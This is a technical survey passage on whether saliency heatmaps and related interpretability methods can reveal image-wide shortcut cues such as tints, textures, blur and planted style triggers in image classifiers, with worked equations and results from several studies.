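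Stammer and colleagues give the example of a zero, in the color of the training nines, that the network labeled a nine. The Grad-CAM heatmap highlighted the zero, which is the correct location because the color is on the digit. But the heatmap would look the same if the network had misread the digit's shape. They point out that the reason for the error is clear only to someone who knows how the training colors were distributed. One heatmap is weak evidence, but more examples would probably look similar, because Grad-CAM gives a single number per position and cannot indicate color.

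*Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024) describes a network that reached nearly 100% accuracy on digits with a different background color for each class. The paper argues that heatmaps would likely highlight the background but couldn't show that its color was the cue. The experiment did not include ordinary heatmaps, so it did not test this prediction.

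A heatmap that highlights the background is a better warning of a planted cue than one that highlights the digit, because the background should be irrelevant. A tint over the whole image covers both the digit and the background, so an inspector loses even that warning.

### Heatmaps that keep the colors apart

Methods that merge the color channels lose much of the information about color, so an obvious remedy is to keep the channels separate. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) introduced FGVis, which can show, in their own colors, the parts of an image that are enough to preserve the network's answer. The resulting pictures were dominated by yellow for school buses, while those for minivans consisted mostly of edges and did not consistently keep the color. To check whether color mattered to the network, the researchers swapped colors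 in the photographs. In 80 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, at least 75% of the images were no longer classified correctly.

*Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020) uses perturbation to draw a separate heatmap for each color. For one traffic sign, the green and blue maps were positive near the rim, which suggests that the rim's bluish color mattered. Many maps for ImageNet photographs showed little dependence on color. Neither paper planted a cue in these tests, and the yellow of a school bus and the blue of a sign belong to objects. The tests show that a heatmap can be made to display color, but they don't show that it would reveal a tint across the whole image.

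The closest test with a planted color comes from *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019). For each of the ten digits, the researchers colored 20% of that digit's training pictures, left all other pictures white, and trained a separate network. They made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, keeping the color channels separate. They then linked each heatmap to its four most similar neighbors and used a clustering program to divide the heatmaps into two groups. If the groups match the colored and white digits, a person can notice that the pictures in one group share a color without having to recognize color in any single heatmap.

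Coloring every validation picture tested which networks relied on color. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was 98% to 99%. For the digits 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, it fell below 30% on colored pictures, and the heatmaps separated clearly into a colored group and a white group. The networks for 2 and 4 had hardly learned the cue, and their heatmaps did not separate. The method failed on 8, where the network often mistook colored digits for eights but the heatmaps did not reveal it.

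Clark and colleagues' results suggest a less favorable explanation, that the heatmaps separated because the pictures had different colors, regardless of what the network had learned. The network for the digit 1 fits this explanation, since its heatmaps separated well even though coloring the pictures confused it comparatively little. The networks for 2 and 4 count against it, because their pictures were colored in the same way and color alone did not split their heatmaps into groups.

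## Do heatmaps reveal a planted texture?

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether heatmaps reveal a planted texture that covers the whole image. Casper and colleagues planted four such textures in a network, but they tested heatmaps only on triggers that fill a small patch. Other experiments limited the texture to half of the background, or compared networks that differed in much more than their use of texture. The most explicit statement is about photo filters and comes from *MISA* (2021), which proposes a way to catch images that carry a planted trigger. It reports that heatmaps over the input pixels can't help detect Instagram filters. The indirect evidence gives little reason to expect better results for textures.

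### What style transfer changes

A texture, such as wood grain, looks much the same wherever one samples it. Texture statistics therefore record which features occur together and ignore where they occur. A common choice is the Gram matrix. If $A^k$ and $A^l$ are two of a network's feature maps, the matrix has the entry

$$G_{kl} = \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\,A^l_{ij}$$

Suppose one filter responds to horizontal lines and another to vertical lines, and each is applied at four positions in a row. In a crosshatched pattern, both filters respond at positions 1 and 3, so both maps are (1, 0, 1, 0) and the filters' Gram matrix entry is 2. In a pattern that alternates between the two kinds of line, the maps are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), and the entry is 0. The entry differs even though each filter responds twice in both patterns. Rearranging the positions in the same way in both maps would not change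 the entry. A heatmap shows positions, but not which features occur together.

Style transfer, which Gatys and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses these statistics to give a photograph $x$ the texture of a style image $s$. It adjusts the pixels of a new image $t$ to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{content}}(t, x) + \alpha \sum_{\text{layers}} \lVert G(t) - G(s) \rVert^2$$

The content term keeps the feature maps of $t$ close to those of the photograph at each position, which preserves the outlines and layout. The style term sums the squared differences between the Gram matrices. Because these matrices contain no information about position, the new texture spreads over both the object and the background.

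*Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (2023) defines style as texture and color together, so a photograph restyled as elephant skin will tend to turn gray. The high success rates of Casper and colleagues' four textures therefore don't show how much of the effect came from texture rather than color. Color alone probably doesn't explain the effect, because many ordinary photographs are mostly gray and the network still classified ordinary pictures nearly as well as before.

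*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, the user study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, suggests relating heatmaps to global image descriptors, such as contrast or brightness. A Gram matrix would be a natural descriptor for texture.

### Heatmaps tested on patches only

Casper and colleagues tested heatmaps under favorable conditions. They assumed that an engineer already had pictures containing the trigger, and asked whether a heatmap would highlight it. They tested 16 methods on a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, including Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, Guided Backpropagation, LIME and occlusion, which is the sliding square of Zeiler and Fergus. The triggers were 64-by-64-pixel patches, such as a smiley or a strawberry, pasted at random places in 224-by-224-pixel pictures.

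For 100 pictures, they computed the correlation between the heatmap's scores $s_i$ and a mask $g_i$ that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(g_i - \bar{g})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (g_i - \bar{g})^2}}$$

The baseline was an edge detector, which uses no information about the network. Only occlusion consistently beat it. The plain gradient, LIME and three other methods did somewhat better on average, and the rest generally did no better than it. Denain and Steinhardt describe the same result more favorably, noting that most methods roughly located the patch. Both descriptions can be true, because an edge detector may also respond strongly to a cartoon face on a photograph.

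This test could not score the style triggers, because their mask covers the whole picture and the formula then becomes zero divided by zero for any heatmap.

Occlusion's success on patches doesn't imply that it will work on textures. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion has known trouble with large features and sets of features, and an elephant-skin texture covers the whole image.

### Generating pictures of the trigger

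Researchers also tested feature-synthesis tools on the same network. These tools generate images that set off a chosen behavior, so an inspector can use one to see what makes the network answer "ice cream." Unlike a heatmap, the tool doesn't need a picture that contains the trigger.

Casper and colleagues tested seven existing tools and two of their own. For each trigger, they kept the 10 most effective of 100 generated images. They showed these to people, who tried to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Each tool had its own group of 100 people, and a tenth group saw the images from all nine tools.

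Even with the best tools, people found the trigger less than half the time on average across all twelve triggers, and no tool succeeded on the style triggers. This is a poor result for a fairly easy question, since people only had to match the generated images to one of eight candidates.

The tools may partly have been searching for the wrong kind of thing. Four of the nine search for a patch to paste into a picture. Casper and colleagues adapted a fifth, TABOR, to allow changes across the entire image, but it also did badly on the patches and objects, so its failure on textures is not very informative. The remaining four generate whole pictures that activate parts of the network, and could in principle have shown a texture.

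*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports four new tools from a competition that used the same network and triggers. One of them, an improved patch generator, beat the earlier record of 49%. Another, TextCAVs, estimates how strongly the network's score for a class responds to a concept such as "spoon", does the same for an untouched network, and lists the words for the concepts with the largest differences. It could name a texture if the right word were among the candidates. But the candidates came from a language model asked to list words similar to the ImageNet classes, so they may have included few words for textures.

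Entrants also had to guess four secret triggers, all of them objects (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), and two entries got all four right. Across both studies, people could find every patch and every object with the help of some tool, but the style triggers remained "elusive". The competition report suggests that current tools may be bad at showing styles, that these triggers may be too hard for ordinary survey participants to interpret, or both. If the triggers are too hard to interpret, the network might be responding to some regularity in the restyled pictures that doesn't match what a person would call elephant skin.

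### Patterns that only a network can see

The BackX benchmark for heatmaps, introduced by Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, comes closer to testing a pattern spread over the picture. One of its two kinds of trigger is a translucent pattern blended into the picture. Yang and colleagues turned this pattern into a watermark with a known mask so that the network would respond to a definite region. They then measured the share of the watermark that the top-scoring pixels cover, much as Sun and colleagues did with their planted cues. Like other overlap scores, this measure can't distinguish between heatmaps when the pattern covers every pixel.

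The heatmaps were no better at locating more visible watermarks than fainter ones, so a texture that is obvious to a person might still not stand out in a heatmap.

The other kind of trigger is an invisible pattern that a separate network computes afresh for each picture. Yang and colleagues score the heatmaps for these triggers with a test that needs no mask. They take the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest, replace them with the same pixels from the clean picture, and check whether the network still gives the planted answer. If $\tilde{x}$ is the picture with the trigger and $x$ the clean one, the repaired picture is

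$$\hat{x} = \tilde{x} \odot (1 - S^{(k)}) + x \odot S^{(k)}$$

where $S^{(k)}$ is a grid with 1 for each selected pixel, a fraction $k$ of the picture, and 0 for the others, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The better the heatmap, the fewer pixels it should take to undo the trigger.

The same test would work for style transfer, because every restyled picture has a clean original. But it did not separate the heatmap methods well on invisible triggers. Class activation maps, which are far too coarse to follow a pattern pixel by pixel, did about as well as the finer methods on small photographs and traffic signs. On ImageNet, even random heatmaps undid the trigger easily, and Yang and colleagues left that combination out. When a fragile pattern covers the whole picture, breaking it anywhere may be enough to undo the trigger, whichever pixels the heatmap selects.

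A texture could cause the reverse problem. As with a tint, restoring part of the picture leaves the cue everywhere else, and that may be enough for the network. A good heatmap and a random one might then both fail for small $k$.

Yang and colleagues also left out perturbation methods, which they consider unreliable and slow. This omission is awkward because the only method that consistently succeeded on Casper and colleagues' patches was a perturbation method.

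### A network trained to ignore texture

Denain and Steinhardt applied heatmaps to a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet, which is almost the opposite of a dataset with a planted texture. Style transfer has given each photograph the texture of a random painting, so texture doesn't help predict the class and the network has to rely more on shape.

The test used the anomaly score, which compares a suspect network's maps with those of 12 normal networks. Four of the methods tested produce heatmaps (Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM and a combination of the last two). The fifth, Caricatures, generates a new picture that activates one of the network's layers in the same way as the original picture. With all five methods, the score distinguished the network trained on stylized pictures from the normal ones.

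This is weak evidence that heatmaps show the use of texture. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs was only 60%, so an inspector could have seen that something was different without heatmaps. The test pictures were also ordinary photographs, which may have been unfamiliar to this network. Either fact could have changed the maps. Denain and Steinhardt say they made their tests easy, so a failure means much more than a pass.

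The methods failed most clearly on another network, which had learned from a version of ImageNet with blurred faces. The blurring lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point, and none of the five methods detected it. Denain and Steinhardt also tried other measures of the distance between maps, and the only detection came from one layer's caricatures with one of those measures. The result shows that a network can lose access to a kind of detail without its heatmaps for typical pictures looking unusual. It doesn't test a planted shortcut, because the blur wasn't a cue for any particular class.

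The heatmaps did differ for harmonicas, the class where blurred faces hurt accuracy most, since people hold them to their mouths. Denain and Steinhardt compared 40 harmonica pictures that contained faces with 40 pictures from all classes. A random harmonica picture had a higher anomaly score than a random picture from the other group 76% to 87% of the time, depending on the heatmap method, against 50% for guessing. But each heatmap explained the class that its own network had predicted. If the network trained on blurred faces called a harmonica something else, its heatmap would differ partly because it explained a different class.

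The same complication would arise with a style trigger. The heatmaps of Casper and colleagues' network would probably differ from normal ones on restyled pictures, if only because the network outputs "ice cream" where others output "dog". But the network loses little accuracy on ordinary pictures, so it resembles the network trained on blurred faces more than the one trained on stylized pictures. An inspector who had only ordinary pictures might well see nothing odd in the heatmaps.

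### Digits on textured backgrounds

Synthetic images allow tighter control. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) introduces Elements, a dataset of simple shapes with adjustable color, size, texture and position. It was designed to test concept activation vectors, and each texture is applied to an individual shape, but a similar dataset could make texture alone determine the label.

The closest existing test of heatmaps is in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (2019). Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues placed handwritten digits on gray backgrounds whose upper and lower halves had different textures. One digit, say the 2, always came with a particular texture in one of the halves. That texture never appeared with any other digit in the strong version of the dataset, but sometimes did in the weak version. The networks performed segmentation, assigning a class to every pixel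 instead of to the whole picture.

Hoyer and colleagues checked that the networks relied on the texture by testing them on pictures where every texture was equally common for every digit. They measured how well each digit's predicted area matched its true area. The match became clearly worse for the digit with the planted texture, and the drop was larger in the strong version.

They then asked which parts of the background supported the network's answer for the digit. Their own method, grid saliency, is a perturbation method. It first replaces the whole background with a flat gray and then looks for the smallest part of it that has to return before the network is as confident as it was originally:

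$$M^* = \arg\min_M \; \lambda \lVert M \rVert_1 + \frac{\lVert R \odot \max(f_c(x) - f_c(x_M),\, 0)\rVert_1}{\lVert R \rVert_1}$$

$M$ is a 4 by 4 grid of values between 0 and 1 that specify how much of the background to restore, $x_M$ is the resulting picture, $R$ marks the digit's pixels, and $f_c$ is the network's output for the digit's class at each pixel. The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty for restoring more background.

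Hoyer and colleagues compared grid saliency with three gradient methods, whose maps they reduced to the same coarse grid. They measured the share of the background's saliency that fell in the half with the planted texture, which would be about 0.5 for random maps. Grid saliency scored above 0.9, while the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were all close to 0.5. Their version of Integrated Gradients averages the gradients without multiplying by the pixel values, so the standard version might have scored differently.

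So a heatmap can locate a planted texture confined to part of the image, but this may not hold for a texture that fills the whole image. There would be no wrong half to rule out, and because grid saliency looks for the smallest sufficient area, it might highlight one small, arbitrary patch if that much texture were enough. Zhou and colleagues' stripe of noise is about the nearest equivalent in photographs, and it too had a border.

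Grid saliency looks only for parts of the background that support an answer, so its maps also missed part of the texture's effect. A network that had learned to link a texture to the 9 became worse at recognizing a 4 on that background, presumably because the texture counted as evidence against a 4.

Results varied widely between textures, even though the averages were near 0.5. With the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, some planted textures received more than their share of the score, while for others most of the score fell in the wrong half. Hoyer and colleagues attribute this to the sensitivity of gradient methods to fine, rapidly changing patterns. If they are right, a busy texture that the network does not use could score higher than a smooth one that it relies on.

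## Why do gradient heatmaps of image-wide cues turn diffuse or trace edges?

Gradient heatmaps of an image-wide cue turn diffuse because each pixel carries only a tiny part of the cue. They trace edges partly because a network can detect a property like sharpness only where brightness changes. Both kinds of map can be correct. But some methods also multiply the gradient by the pixel values, compare the image with an arbitrary baseline or alter the backward pass, and these steps can produce outlines that have little to do with what the network learned.

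### A tiny share for every pixel

A network that measures tint by averaging over $N$ pixels has a derivative of $1/N$ at each of them. This small size matters because most networks also use features smaller than the whole picture. If a network used only the tint, software would rescale the heatmap for display and the map would be flat, as in the four-pixel example.

Suppose a skin classifier adds the average redness of the whole photograph to the average redness of a lesion that covers 5% of it. Both averages have the same weight, but the lesion's is divided among a twentieth as many pixels:

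$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{20}{N} = \frac{21}{N} \ \text{ in the lesion}, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{N} \ \text{ elsewhere}$$

After rescaling, the lesion is 21 times as bright as the rest of the heatmap, so an inspector would probably conclude that the classifier uses only the lesion. Even if the tint had four times the lesion's weight, the lesion would still be six times as bright.

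Noise makes the tint harder still to see. Suppose the derivative at each pixel also includes independent random noise with a standard deviation of $10/N$, ten times the tint's share. No single pixel then reveals the tint, but the sum over all pixels does. The tint's shares add up to 1, while the noise mostly cancels and leaves a standard deviation of $10/\sqrt{N}$, or about 0.045 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The sum also has a simple meaning, since it is the rate at which the output changes when every pixel becomes redder together:

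$$\sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \frac{d}{dt}\,F(x + t\mathbf{1})\Big|_{t=0}$$

Taking absolute values first destroys this information. If the noise is normally distributed, the average absolute derivative is about $8.02/N$ with the tint and $7.98/N$ without it.

The noise level here is invented, but real gradient maps are noisy too. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) compares the frequency spectra of heatmaps for a ResNet50V2. Heatmaps from methods that use the network's gradients had a lot of power at high frequencies, meaning rapid changes from pixel to pixel, while those from methods that only observe its outputs did not. The paper proposes filtering these frequencies out. Such a filter should spare a uniform tint, which has a frequency of zero, but this is an inference and not a result from the paper.

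*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares a local cue with an image-wide one, using handwritten digits. In one version of the data, the brightness of a patch in the top left corner indicated the class, and the heatmaps highlighted that corner. In the other, the intensity of noise scattered over the whole image indicated the class, and the heatmaps of a network with over 99% accuracy looked like those of a network with random weights. Sturmfels and colleagues used expected gradients, which is essentially GradientSHAP, and built the second version to produce this result. They verified that the network relied on the corner patch by removing it, but they report no such check for the scattered noise. A network can reach 99% on ordinary digits without any cue, so the high accuracy doesn't show that the network used the noise.

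### Why a map of sharpness outlines the object

A simple blur detector adds up the squared differences between neighboring pixels:

$$E(x) = \sum_i (x_{i+1} - x_i)^2$$

The table applies it to a row of six pixels with a sharp step from black to white, and to a blurred version of the same row.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp row | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
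| Blurred row | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0 | −2/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |

The detector's output is 1 for the sharp row and 1/3 for the blurred one, so it distinguishes them easily. But its gradient is zero wherever the row is flat and in the middle of the ramp, where a slight change to a pixel makes one step larger and the next one smaller by the same amount. In a photograph, a faithful gradient map of sharpness would therefore outline the object, and an inspector would probably think the network recognizes the object's shape. Rescaling also hides the threefold difference in strength between the two gradients, leaving a pair of equally bright lines in each map, next to each other for the sharp row and three pixels apart for the blurred one.

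Away from the ends of the row, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_i} = -2\,(x_{i-1} - 2x_i + x_{i+1})$$

The part in brackets is the Laplace filter, a standard edge detector that does not use a network. A heatmap that looks like an edge filter's output may therefore not depend on the network at all, or it may exactly describe a network that measures blur.

Real networks are more complicated than this detector. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, derive the gradient for a network with a single 3 by 3 filter $w$, followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions:

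$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

Here $a$ is 1 where the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area, all nine values of $a$ are the same, so the gradient is the same at every pixel. Near an edge, the pattern of $a$ changes, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter's weights are random. The formula also covers a tint. A filter with only positive weights responds everywhere except in black areas, so in a picture without black areas every $a$ is 1 and the map is flat. This proof covers only one layer, and Adebayo and colleagues say only that a similar principle may apply to deeper networks.

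### Multiplying by the pixel values

Integrated Gradients with a black baseline multiplies an averaged gradient by the image. LRP-ε does nearly the same thing, and in ReLU networks without bias terms it equals the gradient times the input.

The multiplication can make a heatmap look like the image even if the gradient is meaningless. Suppose random numbers $u_i$, all from the same distribution, replace the gradient. The average absolute score at a pixel is then

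$$\mathbb{E}\,|x_i u_i| = |x_i|\;\mathbb{E}\,|u_i|$$

which is a copy of the image, apart from its overall brightness. Adebayo and colleagues tried this with random vectors and found that the image's structure dominated, especially for digits on a black background.

They saw the same effect in real networks. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a large image classifier, with random values, starting at the output and working back toward the input. The Integrated Gradients map of a bird still showed a recognizable bird after they had randomized several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar to the original. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. The signs evidently depended on what the network had learned, but the usual display omits them.

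Multiplying by the pixel value probably also explains much of what happened when Clark and colleagues stored white as zero. In an equivalent network, replacing each value $v$ with $1 - v$ only flips the sign of the gradient, but it changes the multiplier from $v$ to $1 - v$, so light areas lose score and dark areas gain it. GradientSHAP and LRP-ε, which both multiply, showed the reversal in every condition. This explanation is an inference because Clark and colleagues trained new networks on the recoded images instead of converting the old ones.

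### Black, white and shifted baselines

Integrated Gradients gives no credit to black pixels when the baseline is black, and changing the baseline can move credit elsewhere. The next table shows Integrated Gradients for the blur detector and the sharp row.

| Baseline | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mid-gray | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
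| White | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The detector and the picture are the same each time, and the scores always add up to 1, but the credit for the edge can go to the white side, to both sides or to the black side.

Sturmfels and colleagues found the same problem in photographs, where a black baseline left the black parts of a killer whale unhighlighted. They compared several alternative baselines, including an image in which every pixel is as different as possible from the original, a blurred copy of the original, random noise, and an average over many training images.

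No alternative is neutral toward image-wide cues. If a network measures average redness, a blurred baseline gives each pixel a score of

$$\frac{x_i - \tilde{x}_i}{N}$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ is the pixel's value in the blurred copy. Blurring hardly changes the average color, so the scores add up to about zero. They are largest where a pixel differs from its surroundings, so the map of a pure tint detector traces edges. Sturmfels and colleagues warn more generally that this baseline favors fine detail. The most informative baseline would be the same photograph without the tint, which would give a flat map whose total is the tint's whole effect. Choosing it requires already suspecting the tint.

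To compare baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 correctly classified photographs and recorded how fast the output fell. Noise and training images did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did as well as they did when the test blurred the pixels instead of replacing them with an average value, so the ranking depended partly on how the test removed pixels. In another test, they removed a box around each heatmap's center of mass. Every baseline did only slightly better than random scores in that test, and they don't name any baseline as the best overall.

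Even adding the same number to every pixel can change some heatmaps. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, took a network that classifies digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then shifted every picture by $m = -1$ and adjusted the biases in the network's first layer to compensate:

$$b_2 = b_1 - w^T m \quad\Rightarrow\quad w^T(x + m) + b_2 = w^T x + b_1$$

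The two networks have the same outputs and gradients, so the shift has no effect on the decision. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave identical heatmaps for both networks. Gradient times input gave different heatmaps, because each score changes from $g_i x_i$ to $g_i(x_i + m_i)$. LRP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero also gave different heatmaps. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gave identical ones, because black moved from 0 to −1 along with the images.

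A shift that varied across the image was harder to keep out of the maps. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern to every image, it appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps with every baseline they tried, even though the network had been adjusted to cancel it out.

Someone who knows about the shift can avoid this failure by adding the same pattern to the baseline. This leaves $x - x'$ and the gradients unchanged, so the original heatmap returns. An inspector who receives a finished network may not know how its developers prepared the images, though. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalizing the data, but add that this can't guarantee reliable maps for every possible transformation.

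### Guided Backpropagation and edge filters

Guided Backpropagation passes the constant-shift test but fails a more basic one. When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of their networks, its heatmaps hardly changed, even with every layer random. The heatmaps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM did change. A method that gives nearly the same heatmap for a trained network and a random one can't show whether the trained network has learned a tint. Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector.

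Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), cited by Adebayo and colleagues, offer a theoretical explanation for this result. They conclude that Guided Backpropagation and deconvolution partly reconstruct the input image. Under certain conditions, including random weights, the maps from these methods don't depend on what the network has learned. The proof doesn't cover every trained network, and in Clark and colleagues' experiment, deconvolution's lightness scores did follow the training slightly, unlike those of the other methods.

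*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticizes the randomization test, citing evidence that randomly initialized networks are surprisingly capable and arguing that the test should separate the network's effect on the map from other factors. On tasks designed to make that separation, Guided Backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient, so its failure on the randomization test may depend on the kind of picture and task.

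Edge filters have also beaten heatmap methods at locating a planted object. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) added T-shaped or L-shaped blocks to backgrounds of noise or photographs and tested 16 methods on three kinds of network. A Laplace edge filter beat nearly every method when the shapes could appear anywhere on a smoothed noise background, and also in a task where the class depended on whether two shapes had the same sign.

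Sharp shapes on a smooth background are ideal for an edge filter, so this doesn't prove that the methods are edge detectors. The shapes in the first task were also unusually conspicuous. Edge filters had the same advantage over a later method, PatternLocal. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) reports that PatternLocal clearly beat the other heatmap methods in that task, but was only comparable to the Laplace and Sobel edge filters, or worse.

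The smoothed backgrounds also reveal another reason for diffuse maps. Smoothing makes nearby pixels vary together, which turns the background into a suppressor. A network can use it to estimate the noise underneath a shape and subtract it. Suppose an object pixel is $x_1 = y + d$, where $y$ indicates the class and $d$ is the lighting, and a background pixel is $x_2 = d$. The best answer is then

$$y = x_1 - x_2$$

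and both pixels have derivatives of the same size. In most of the XAI-TRIS tasks, heatmaps did worse on smoothed backgrounds than on unsmoothed noise. Clark and colleagues attribute this to the suppressors and count the background's score as an error, although the network does use those pixels.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have a limit that no choice of baseline removes. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove it for every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its average output for the baselines. It is linear if, for a model that adds up a separate function of each pixel, each pixel's score depends only on that pixel's function.

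Imagine an inspector who wants to know whether the output responds to small changes in one pixel. She can apply any rule she likes to the heatmap. Call the rule's specificity the chance that it correctly reports "no response" and its sensitivity the chance that it correctly reports "response", in each case for the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

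A coin flip reaches this limit. The theorem has two conditions:

- The baseline must sometimes give the pixel a value outside the small range that the inspector asks about.
- The set of possible models must include those that behave as she suspects near the image and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Sufficiently large ReLU networks meet this condition.

If a picture has a single pixel with value 0.8 and the baseline is 0, completeness forces the score to be $F(0.8) - F(0)$. Two models that agree at 0 and 0.8 therefore get the same score, even if one is flat around 0.8 and the other is steep. For larger pictures, the proof adds up such one-pixel functions.

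Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of pixels, so it can also cover a tint. For $k$ pixels, the extension needs models with up to $2^k$ linear pieces. That number is enormous for a photograph, though the models in the proof are still simple sums. Under the extension's conditions, an inspector using Integrated Gradients or SHAP scores isn't guaranteed to distinguish a model that responds to a slight tint from one that ignores it.

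The theorem is about the worst case. It doesn't show that training produces such models, and an inspector who knows more about the model may do better than chance. It also doesn't cover the plain gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove is always enough to answer the question for small enough changes. That fits the earlier calculation, where the sum of the derivatives gave the exact response to a slight tint, but that sum is a single number for the whole picture, not a heatmap.

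Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on digits, clothing and small photographs. They checked whether a pixel's heatmap score predicted whether changing that pixel by up to 10% of its range would affect the output unusually strongly. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to chance, as the theorem suggests, but so did the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME. Dilution may be part of the reason, since smaller changes sometimes left the computed output exactly the same.

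Other theorems concern features that vary together, as neighboring pixels in a photograph do. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete. If two equally good networks rely on two pixels in opposite orders, a faithful ranking of those pixels has to change from one network to the other, so it can't be stable. For a tint, many different weightings of the pixels work about equally well, so retraining a network could change which pixels its heatmap highlights without changing how much the network relies on the tint.

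*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for scores for whole groups. The natural group for a tint would be every pixel in the picture.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering a specific question by running the model many times. For one feature, let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest change in output that matters, $\delta$ the range of the feature to search, and $L$ the fastest rate at which the output can change. With $n$ random trials, the test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

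$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

They estimate that ten watermark pixels would take about 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels. But a tint of adjustable strength is one feature, however many pixels it changes, and with the same values the formula gives a sensitivity of 92% after five runs. An inspector could treat the tint as one feature only after thinking to test for it.

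### Scoring colors, scales and frequencies

Some remedies take the gradient with respect to something other than pixels. One coefficient can represent the overall level of red, $z_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_i x_i$, while the others describe differences between areas. For a network that measures average redness, the derivative with respect to $z_0$ is $1/\sqrt{N}$. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that is 224 times the derivative at a single pixel. If the coefficients are on the same scale as the pixels, independent noise has the same strength in both. The tint that was ten times weaker than the noise at each pixel is then about 22 times stronger than the noise in $z_0$.

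This arithmetic is the reason for using wavelets for an image-wide cue. Kasmi and colleagues evaluated wavelet heatmaps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with the insertion and deletion tests.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients on wavelets | 0.447 | 0.049 |
| SmoothGrad on wavelets | 0.419 | 0.097 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.364 | 0.303 |
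| Integrated Gradients on pixels | 0.113 | 0.113 |

The improvement over pixels is large, but the comparison may not be entirely fair, because deleting a coarse wavelet coefficient changes a whole area of the image while deleting a pixel changes almost nothing.

Kasmi and colleagues added up the scores at each scale for an ordinary ResNet and for three trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny image changes designed to fool a network. The ordinary network relied more on fine scales and the others more on coarse ones, which agrees with earlier work that removed frequencies from the images. Scores by scale can therefore reflect a difference between networks that affects the whole image. They might also reflect a reliance on blur, but these networks had no planted cue.

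Fourier methods drop position altogether and score an image's frequency components instead. *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models* (2024) finds that vision transformers, a newer type of image network, need only 4% of an image's frequency components to classify 80% of ImageNet samples correctly. The important components were also concentrated in similar parts of the spectrum from one image to the next, unlike the important pixels. A uniform tint would change only one component per color channel, and blur would weaken a band of high frequencies. These methods could therefore give an image-wide cue a definite location in the spectrum, which it lacks among the pixels, but only a test with a planted tint or blur would show whether people can recognize it there.

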